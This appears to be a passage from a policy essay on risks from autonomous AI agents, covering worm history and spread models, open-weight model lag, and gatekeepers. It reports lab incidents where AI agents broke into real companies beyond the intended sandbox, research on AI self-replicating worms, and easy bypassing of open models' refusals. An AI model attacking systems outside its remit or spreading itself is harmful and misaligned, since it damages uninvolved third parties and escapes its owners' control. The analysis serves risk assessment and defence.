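| An internal research model (one run) | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

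Mythos 5 used its free email account to register the software package, which stayed online for about an hour. The security company's scanner downloaded the package automatically, so the model had no indication that the company existed. An agent's reach can therefore include people whom neither the agent nor its owner has taken into account.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were attempting the task it had given them and mostly believed the targets were fictional. None of the models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, since few owners tell an agent to break into a company.

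Anthropic's incidents are in one respect more relevant to hobbyists than OpenAI's, because Claude used basic techniques against weak passwords and poorly protected systems, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws. Such basic attacks probably need much less computing power, and the gym agent did something comparable with an older model. Against targets like these, the owner's wealth may matter less than the quality of the defences.

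### Careful institutions that took the risk

These delegators do not divide neatly into careful institutions and reckless amateurs. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the richest AI companies, and they ran these tests partly to learn how dangerous their models were before releasing them. AISI, a government evaluator, has had trouble too, and has published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its own cybersecurity tests.

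Both companies had switched off some of the safeguards that their customers get, in order to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, and Anthropic believes its own would have blocked what Claude did. If they are right, a hobbyist who pays for one of these models gets a more restricted agent than the laboratory was running. But both companies were defending their products after an embarrassing failure. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home gets none of those safeguards.

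The incidents also show that a low-stakes trial, of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, can be dangerous. The laboratories thought they were running one, since a sealed environment full of fictional companies seems like a place where nothing important can go wrong. Anthropic now acknowledges that an advanced agent can be a substantial threat even when the environment contains nothing sensitive. The safety of a trial depends on the barriers around it, and an agent that is good at finding weaknesses may find one in those barriers.

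Hobbyists' agents may have caused similar breaches that nobody has noticed. Anthropic discovered its three incidents only because it reviewed its records, and the two organisations it managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. Few private owners keep such records, and fewer still would search them for break-ins, so the lack of similar reports is weak evidence that hobbyists' agents have stayed within their owners' resources.

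## What self-spreading programs released by individuals show

People released self-spreading programs long before AI agents existed, and the results are fairly well documented. A computer worm copies itself between machines without anyone's help. Its author needs little money, because most of the computers it runs on belong to strangers. Worms therefore show how far the effects of one person's release can exceed that person's means. They are weaker evidence of how often a careless owner would cause such a release, because a worm's author intends to enter other people's computers and most owners of AI agents do not.

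### A graduate student and a tenth of the internet

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet. At the time, the internet connected about 60,000 computers and mainly served researchers. The worm got in through flaws in common software and by guessing weak passwords, then copied itself repeatedly until the machines slowed or stopped. The US Congress's audit office dates the first reports to 9 p.m. (GAO 1989). By early the next morning, the worm had reached thousands of machines, including some at NASA and a national laboratory.

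The usual figure of 6,000 machines infected by the Morris worm is poorly supported. It came from the press and reportedly began with an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the computers at MIT. Someone then applied that percentage to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) gives a figure of at least one computer in 20, or about 3,000. Cost estimates are even less certain, ranging from $100,000 to $10 million.

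Even 1,000 machines is a lot for one student's program to disrupt. The worm destroyed no files, but computer experts believed that a slightly different version could have erased them or stayed hidden for weeks. The defences of the time did little to stop the worm from spreading, so the damage was mild largely because of how Morris had written it.

Morris resembles the careless owner of an AI agent more than any other well-known worm author does. Orman leaves open whether Morris's worm was the internet's first experiment with a program that travels between machines or an act of vandalism, though a court later convicted him. Administrators had to do the same work to clean up their computers either way.

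### How one infected machine becomes thousands

A simple formula describes how a worm spreads. Let N be the number of machines it can infect and I the number infected at a given moment. Each infected machine passes the worm to β others a day while nearly all of them are still uninfected, and owners clean a share δ of the infected machines each day. The number of infected machines then changes at the rate

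dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − δI

The first part, new infections, shrinks as I approaches N because more of the worm's attempts reach machines that already have it. The second part is cleaning, and the formula assumes that a cleaned machine can catch the worm again.

Suppose β is 2 and δ is 0.5 a day. At first the number of infected machines grows at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 a day, so it doubles about every 11 hours. Growth stops when new infections equal cleanings, which happens when I/N = 1 − δ/β, or 75%. If owners clean machines fast enough that δ is above 2, the number falls from the start and the outbreak dies out.

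The resources of the worm's author hardly matter in this model. Starting the worm on 100 machines instead of one puts the outbreak about three days ahead, and it levels off at the same 75%. A single copy may fail because the machine's owner removes it before it spreads. With these rates, the chance that an outbreak dies out this way is δ/β, or 25%, if it starts from one machine, and about 0.1% if it starts from five.

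One person can start an outbreak, but everyone else's precautions determine how large it gets. If a worm tries machines at random and half of them have a patch, which is a software update that removes the flaw, half of its attempts fail. β then falls from 2 to 1, and the worm levels off at half of the unpatched machines, or a quarter of the total. Once three quarters of the machines have the patch, β is down to 0.5 and the outbreak cannot grow, so the owners who installed the patch also protect those who did not.

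### Ten minutes in January 2003

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, spread through a flaw in Microsoft database software too quickly for anyone to respond. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) calculated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. They counted at least 75,000 infections. Their growth model is the formula above without the cleaning term, which is reasonable because the outbreak was nearly complete before administrators began to react.

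Slammer sent so much traffic that networks failed, which cancelled flights, put cash machines out of service and interfered with elections, even though the program contained no instructions to do damage. It was 376 bytes long. Its author had made mistakes in the code that chose which addresses to attack, so any one copy would never try large parts of the internet, but there were enough copies to cover those parts anyway.

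Nobody has publicly established who released Slammer, so it may have been more than one person. Its small size and its errors suggest that writing it did not require a large organisation. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but the owners of the 75,000 infected machines had not installed it.

### Mirai and the people who copied it

Three Americans in their early twenties created Mirai, which appeared in August 2016 and infected cheap devices such as home routers, security cameras and video recorders. It got in by trying a short list of common and factory-set passwords, which many owners had never changed. Each infected device joined a botnet, a group of machines that one operator can command remotely. The operators used the botnet to overwhelm websites with traffic.

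The most detailed study, *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017), tracked the botnet for seven months. Mirai began with a two-hour scan from a single internet address. About 40 minutes later the botnet appeared, with 834 devices in the first minute and 64,500 within 20 hours. It doubled in size about every 75 minutes at first, then settled at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices.

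The formula predicts this kind of levelling-off when owners remove infections without removing their cause. Restarting a device deleted Mirai, but the device could be infected again if it still had its old password.

In September 2016 Mirai attacked Krebs on Security, a journalist's website, with more than 600 gigabits of traffic a second, one of the largest attacks recorded until then. If 250,000 devices took part, each had to send only about 2.4 megabits a second, less than many video streams use. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that a novice's methods, applied to enough weak devices, could threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet.

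People other than Mirai's creators helped it reach its often-quoted peak of 600,000 devices. On 30 September someone published its source code on a hacking forum, and others began to run their own versions. One version added a way to infect certain home routers, and the total briefly reached 600,000 after it appeared in late November. That version also caused an outage at the German telephone company Deutsche Telekom. The October attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, came from a different group of servers from those behind the original botnet.

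Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 such groups with no shared infrastructure, though they could not prove that each had a different operator. So Mirai is evidence of what a few young people could do with very little. It is also evidence of what happens when they give everyone else the means to do the same, and this second effect accounts for the record size.

### How the outbreaks ended

Cleaning infected machines stops a worm only if owners do it quickly enough. Assuming that hardly anyone was cleaning machines at the start, an outbreak cannot grow if owners clean infected machines, on average, within about 1.44 times its early doubling time.

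| Worm | Early doubling time | Machines infected | Average cleaning time needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | at least 75,000 | 12 seconds |
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | over 359,000 | 53 minutes |
| Mirai (2016) | 75 minutes | 600,000 at its peak | 108 minutes |

No human administrator could have responded within the first of these times, and few home camera owners would respond within the last. The responses that worked therefore mostly reduced the damage or prevented reinfection after the worm had spread.

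During the Morris worm outbreak, many sites disconnected their computers from the internet, which protected them but also cut them off from news about how to remove the worm. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted patches by the end of the day after the worm's release, and most sites were free of it by the next evening. GAO found that more than a month later, several software vendors had still not supplied patches for the two flaws. Users had not known whom to tell during the outbreak, so agencies created computer emergency response centres, whose staff collect reports and circulate fixes.

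Filtering worked well against Slammer's traffic. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the type of message it used, which few important services needed, and networks recovered. But Moore and colleagues point out that filtering did not limit the number of infections, because it began long after the worm had reached nearly every vulnerable machine. They regard Slammer as an ideal case for filtering. If the worm had used the same kind of traffic as web browsing, blocking that traffic might have caused more disruption than the worm did.

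A few telecommunications companies probably contributed most to Mirai's decline. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the November attack, which helped even customers who knew nothing about Mirai. By late February 2017, the total number of infections had fallen to about 100,000. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, and that network and two others accounted for about 30% of the overall fall since September. Antonakakis and colleagues infer from this that some operators took action, although they did not observe it.

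Takedowns and arrests were less effective once the code was public. A botnet's operator sends commands through servers, and removing those servers leaves the infected devices without instructions. But Akamai, a company that defends websites, saw 484 servers sending commands to Mirai devices, so removing one operator's servers left many others running. A journalist named one of Mirai's authors in January 2017, and police arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack in February, but people who had downloaded the code still had it.

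Copies of Mirai outlasted the original by years. *Examining Mirai's Battle over the Internet of Things*, which followed *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, used 7,500 decoy devices and recorded 300 million attempts to break into them. It describes dozens of later botnets, attributes much of their growth to Mirai's published code, and finds that their authors adopted each other's methods.

Kapoor and Narayanan find this history encouraging. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that society dealt with worms through better operating systems, automated testing, quick patching and payments to people who report flaws, and never had to restrict access to computers. They admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

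The internet survived and most of the damage was temporary, but people were slow to learn from the attacks. Mirai got into devices by guessing weak passwords, as the Morris worm had done 28 years earlier. The makers of cheap cameras had little reason to apply the lesson, because the victims of an attack were usually not their customers. Defences improved most where the people who could improve them also suffered from the attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about cautious delegators depends on the same condition.

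### AI programs that spread in the laboratory

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can make a worm that adapts to the machines it meets. In the fullest published test, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and gave each one common security weaknesses. Their program used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In 15 seven-day runs with no human direction, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

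The program also used published security notices to exploit three flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. It ran the model on the machines it had taken over, so additional infections cost the attacker nothing and no AI company could refuse it service.

The program's speed is less alarming. It went from one machine to about 21 in a week, which amounts to doubling every 1.6 days, although growth may have been faster at first and slowed as targets ran out. By the formula, defenders could stop a program that spreads at that rate by cleaning each machine within a little over two days. The share of machines infected can't be used to estimate the share that would be infected on the real internet, because the researchers had made every machine vulnerable. They also left out features that would have made the program harder to detect. The paper is a preprint that has not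 finished peer review, and only people the university approves will be able to examine the code.

Models have quickly improved at a simpler test, in which a model tries to copy itself to one vulnerable machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports success rates of 6% for Claude Opus 4 and 81% for Opus 4.6, which was copying an open-weight model instead of its own parameters.

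### Where a worm and an AI agent differ

Slammer ran on any machine with the right flaw, and Mirai ran on cameras, but a capable model needs much more bandwidth and computing power. Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that copied itself across three continents in a test, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 54 gigabytes, over 140 million times the size of Slammer. One copy would take about 72 minutes to arrive on a connection of 100 megabits a second. Within 72 minutes of its release, Slammer had finished spreading and administrators were filtering its traffic. Compression can reduce the model's transfer time to perhaps 20 minutes, but the receiving machine still needs a powerful processor.

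The program can still spread to weaker machines, because in the experiment by Guan and colleagues these could use a model running elsewhere. But it then depends on a smaller number of powerful machines, which belong disproportionately to companies and universities with staff to look after them. Alternatively, it can use a commercial model through an account, which the provider can close.

Adaptability helps the attacker. Slammer used only one flaw, so patching that flaw made a machine immune to it. A program that can look for another way in would be stopped only if the machine had no other weakness it could use. Suppose every machine starts with three flaws and 80% of owners fix each one. Only 20% of machines are then open to a worm that can use just the first flaw, and with β at 2 and δ at 0.5 it dies out. If owners fix the flaws independently of one another, 49% of machines still have at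 least one, and infections by a program that can use all three flaws level off at about 24% of all machines. In reality, owners tend to fix everything or nothing. If they always did, only 20% of machines would be open to the adaptable program, and it would also die out.

Patching was unreliable even against worms whose code did not change. In 2017 WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service and NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage, months after a patch was available for the flaw both used. Western governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia, so the two are poor evidence about lone individuals. The most costly worms seem to have come from states. The individuals' worms that people remember are the ones that succeeded, and nobody knows how many others stopped after infecting a few machines.

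Defenders can use the same adaptability. Guan and colleagues suggest turning their program into a tool that finds and repairs weaknesses on an organisation's own network. They also recommend dividing networks so that access to one machine does not give access to the rest. Large organisations are likely to adopt these measures first, and Mirai's history suggests that home devices would be protected last.

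An AI agent may also spread something without breaking into any computer. Guan and colleagues cite work by Cohen and others on text that gets AI email assistants to pass it on. Each recipient's assistant already has a model and an email account, so the sender needs no hardware. How far such a message travels depends on how much autonomy other owners have given their assistants. β is highest if every assistant sends email unsupervised, and it falls with each message an owner refuses to approve.

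The evidence on approval prompts suggests that this would help less than one might hope. Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If owners refused the same share of these messages, β would fall from 2 to about 1.7, and with δ at 0.5 the message would still reach 71% of assistants instead of 75%. The more attentive participants in Yan's experiment blocked 59.6% of unnecessary actions, and if owners refused at that rate, the message would reach 38% of assistants. It would die out only if owners refused at least three quarters of the time.

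## How far open-weight models trail, and what the delay buys

An owner who runs an open-weight model is as independent of AI companies as the worm that Guan and colleagues built. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can scan users' requests, block some of them, improve its safeguards after an attack and close accounts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. People can then copy the model and run it privately. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps little, because someone who has the weights can often train the refusals away.

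Recent open models have hardly needed such treatment. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI has no such interest and also met little resistance from DeepSeek's model.

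Most people who choose open-weight models have ordinary reasons. Their data stays on their own machines, the model never changes without warning, and it may cost less. Until recently, these models were poor at running agents. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's products successful.

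### Measuring the lag

The open-weight lag is the time open-weight models take to reach a level that the best closed models have already reached. Researchers measure it by finding when closed models had the same score as a given open model. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Closed models had therefore passed its level at least five months earlier.

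These scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI uses a more lenient test. It recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Epoch applied this test to the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher would raise the average to six months. An Epoch AI study from October 2025 had put the lag at three months.

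Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so the index doesn't include those models.

AISI measured hacking ability separately in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns that the tests don't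 measure abilities other than hacking, and that open models may take longer to match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking. But it rated the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. So a model can lag by different amounts on different skills.

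Later figures are similar. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index of hacking ability to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

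The newest estimate of the lag is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another general index and counts back to the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

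### From months to capability

A lag in months means little without the speed of progress. Suppose the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every d months. If open models trail by L months, closed models can complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, open models that lag by four months can complete tasks half as long as closed models can. When closed models can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, open models can do tasks that take eight. The table applies the same doubling time to the other estimates of the lag.

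| Estimate | Lag | Closed models' advantage in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 2 times |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 3.4 times |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 2.8 to 3.4 times |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | 93 days | 1.7 times |

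These factors are rough because different skills improve at different speeds. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study of hacking tasks, allows a check because it provides both the doubling time and the lag. According to a summary of the study, the length of task that models could complete doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024, and the open model GLM-5 trailed by 5.7 months, which is again a factor of two.

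The same study suggests that an owner can make up for a lag by spending more. GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures and let it read and write more text, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the increase equals about ten months of progress. Open models also tend to be cheap to run. AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt at its simulated network with Claude Opus, and estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But more attempts do not always help, since V4-Pro still did not get as far as the others.

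A constant lag also does not limit what open models can eventually do. Four months after the example above, closed models would manage 32-hour tasks and open models 16-hour ones. The owner of an unsupervised agent would then have capabilities that only closed models offered four months earlier.

### The head start for defenders

The lag gives defenders time to see a capability in closed models, and use it to look for weaknesses, before anyone can run it without supervision. Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026, when it judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks,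 so the head start had lasted about five months.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of the defenders that used this time well. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla released 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview helped with 271 fixes in a single version of the browser, and Mozilla rated 180 of those flaws highly serious. But withholding the model does not explain all of Mozilla's progress. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says its staff had already found an impressive number of previously unknown flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use.

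The head start is enough only if defenders finish within it. If repairs take R months from the day a capability appears in closed models, and open models match it after L months, systems are exposed for

R − L months

or not at all if R is smaller than L. With a six-month repair and a four-month lag, they are exposed for two months. An organisation that waits two months before it starts is exposed for four.

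This two-month gap will keep recurring as AI improves, because new closed models will find weaknesses that older ones missed. If every repair takes six months, open models can at any moment exploit the weaknesses that closed models first revealed four to six months earlier. Defenders can close the gap only by repairing faster or by removing whole classes of weakness at once.

A four-month lag is long enough for some repairs. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes the custom of giving a software maker up to 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it makes it public. That leaves about a month for customers to install the fix. But a hospital or factory may need longer. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), companies often have to test a fix in case it crashes their systems, and many fixes require shutting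 machines down for a while.

The fix also creates a danger during this time, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes, which used to require scarce experts. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, produced working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet sent to users. Each cost roughly $1,000, which some hobbyists could afford. Open models don't have to discover these flaws themselves, so defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

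The delay also does nothing about harms that software patches cannot prevent, such as the hostile blog post about Scott Shambaugh.

### What shortens the lag and what lengthens it

Open developers can catch up through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger closed models. This can save them much of the work of discovering how to produce those answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says many people attribute the rapid progress of Chinese models largely to this practice, though several of the companies deny it.

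Further training can also improve a model quickly without replacing its base model. GLM-5.3 came about two months after GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that both use the same base model and "every gain comes from post-training", meaning training applied to a finished base model. Z.ai wanted the model to be better at programming and able to find security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it also more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of exploiting such flaws, which Z.ai had not intended. Someone who downloads the model to write ordinary software also gets a capable hacking tool with weak safeguards, which matters if they are careless.

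The hardware a model needs adds a further delay for people who want to run it at home. Raschka lists Amazon Ergo at about 1.1 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 2.2 terabytes, about 40 times as much as the Qwen model that copied itself across three continents. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. If task length doubles every four months, a full year's delay means an eightfold difference in task length. Users can avoid most of this extra wait by renting a powerful server, but the company that owns the server can cut them off.

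Other forces could lengthen the lag for everyone. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has tightened rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to chips. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. The article estimates that the lag could reach nine months if these measures hold Chinese developers back. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days at release is evidence against that forecast so far.

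Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights or withhold them. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, and Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service. But this restraint works only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and the number of companies able to make such a model matters more than the caution of any one of them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were pressing ahead with open models that are good at hacking while some American companies slowed their releases.

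### Bold owners who do not have to wait

All of this assumes a bold owner needs open weights, but most of the hobbyists described earlier did not. The gym agent, for example, ran on Claude. Private users can cheaply rent some of the world's most capable models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown promoting access to GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month.

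These owners face no lag as long as the provider allows what they are doing. A provider may refuse to help someone attack a bank, but managing an inbox, trading cryptocurrency or running a small business all night are ordinary uses. The lag therefore restrains people whose purposes a provider would block, but does little about carelessness in permitted uses.

This distinction can stop holding partway through a task, as it did when the gym agent went from booking classes to exploiting a flaw. The provider of a closed model at least has a chance to detect this and change the model for everyone, whereas each owner of an open model would have to install the fix, and some would never hear of it.

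### Restricting releases or strengthening defences

Kapoor and Narayanan think the short lag is a reason to put defence first. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling certain products. They call limiting dangerous capabilities to a few organisations nonproliferation, by analogy with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls have been enormously costly, but they were at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. Developers know the main techniques, open models are months behind, and companies sell access to their best models widely. They conclude that restriction can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most.

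They also argue that a government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep adding controls, first restricting open weights, then paid access to closed models, and perhaps licensing each release. They think this system would be brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions would fail all at once, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its defences in the meantime.

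They rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, because slow adoption does not hold attackers back. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and for rewards to people who report flaws in those organizations' systems. For biological threats, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which works whether or not the customer used AI.

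The history of worms gives them some support, and they add another precedent. For years, free programs have searched software for flaws on a scale that no human could match. Defenders gained more than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But a person still has to turn the flaws these programs find into attacks, while GLM-5.3 can do both steps. The precedent is therefore weaker for an unsupervised agent than for a tool used by a security team.

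Restricting a release can help even if the restriction is temporary. In the earlier example, holding back an open model for two more months would remove the exposure completely, because the six-month repair would then finish in time. A developer can also end a delay at any time, but it can't withdraw weights once they are published. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They think government evaluations before release could help by giving defenders more time, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

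The value of a delay depends on how long repairs take. If a hospital needs two years to replace old equipment, two more months of delay reduce its exposure only from 20 months to 18. For organisations like this, Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the delay is no substitute for better defences. But slow repair also worries people who want restrictions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic of open releases says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

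The same article describes a drawback of restricting open models. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence built against one attack can stop millions more. A rule that kept capable open models from attackers would also have kept GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. According to the article, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the hacking ability of new models reportedly excludes open ones, so the reviews may miss the models whose release nobody can reverse.

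Kapoor and Narayanan's position is weakest on whether anyone will do what they recommend. They admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, that it requires many bodies to cooperate, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. Restriction is tempting because it can start with a single order to a few companies. But it would not affect an owner whose agent runs on a $20 subscription, while better defences would also limit what that agent could do.

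## Businesses and platforms that can refuse an agent

Even a capable agent needs other firms' cooperation for most of what it does. It cannot buy a train ticket unless a website shows it the timetable, a bank approves the payment and the railway accepts the order. Gatekeepers are businesses or platforms that can refuse an agent the cooperation it needs. They can therefore stop an agent even after its owner has given it full permission. But they have to recognise the agent, and refusing it achieves little if a competitor will accept it.

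### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an owner tells an agent to buy headphones for under $100. The agent's software, which runs on the owner's computer or a rented server, sends the request to a model at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The software follows the model's suggestions to open a shop's website, log in to the owner's account, pick a pair and enter a card number. The card network passes the payment request to the owner's bank. If the bank approves it, the shop still decides whether to send the headphones.

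| Gatekeeper | What it can see | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The owner's instructions, the actions the model proposes and most of what the agent reads | Forbidden uses, signs of a stolen account, very heavy use |
| Hosting company | The customer's payment details and the agent's traffic | Complaints from other sites, unpaid bills |
| Website | The visitor's internet address, browser and behaviour | Load on its servers, copying of its content, lost advertising |
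| Identity check | A password, email address, phone number or identity document | Signs of a fake or borrowed identity |
| Card network and bank | The card, the amount, the shop and the time | Suspected fraud, too little money |
| Seller | The order, the delivery address and the customer's history | Suspected fraud or resale, a rule against agents |

No business that can refuse an agent sees the whole purchase. The bank does not know what the owner asked for, and the shop does not know what else the agent is doing. The model provider sees the most, but an owner can split the work among several providers, as MJ Rathbun's owner did.

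Some purchases involve fewer companies that can refuse the agent. An agent on a home computer has no hosting company, and a large shop usually runs its own website. That leaves four points where the headphone purchase could be refused: the model provider, the shop, the identity check and the payment. If the owner runs an open-weight model at home, the model provider can't refuse the purchase either, which leaves three.

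### How alternatives weaken a refusal

An agent has to get past every step, but at each one it may be able to choose among several firms. Suppose there are s steps with n firms at each, and every firm refuses the agent with probability q, independently of the others. The agent fails at a step only if all n firms refuse, which has probability q^n. So

P(the agent gets through) = (1 − q^n)^s

With four steps, the results are:

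| Firms at each step | Each refuses 90% of the time | Each refuses 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.008% |
| 20 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 98% | 2.4% |

Even if every firm turns away nine agents in ten, an agent that can choose from 20 firms at each step will probably complete its purchase. The bracketed part of the formula is the formula for the unilateralist's curse, with firms in place of people. Once the least cautious owner lets an agent try something, the agent can continue if the least cautious firm at each step accepts it.

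Independence is a strong assumption. If 18 of the 20 firms always refuse and two always accept, an agent that tries them all gets through every time, even though the firms still refuse 90% of the time on average. If all 20 use the same list of banned agents, they act like a single firm and the agent's chance at that step is 10%. With 20 independent firms at each of three steps and a shared list at the fourth, the chance of getting through all four falls from 60% to about 7%.

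The number of alternatives also depends on the agent's task. An agent buying headphones can choose from thousands of shops, but an agent moving a person's savings has to use the one bank that holds them. There are also many email providers, which is how Claude Mythos 5 found one that would accept it during Anthropic's security exercise. The formula covers only agents that use a service in the normal way, not those that break into a system, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

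### When model providers refuse

A model provider can halt an agent immediately, because the agent cannot choose its next action without the model. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped people from running OpenClaw on its flat-rate Claude subscriptions, mainly because agents that work around the clock use so much computing power. This made always-on agents more expensive, but owners could keep them running with the same permissions by paying for each request or switching to another company's model.

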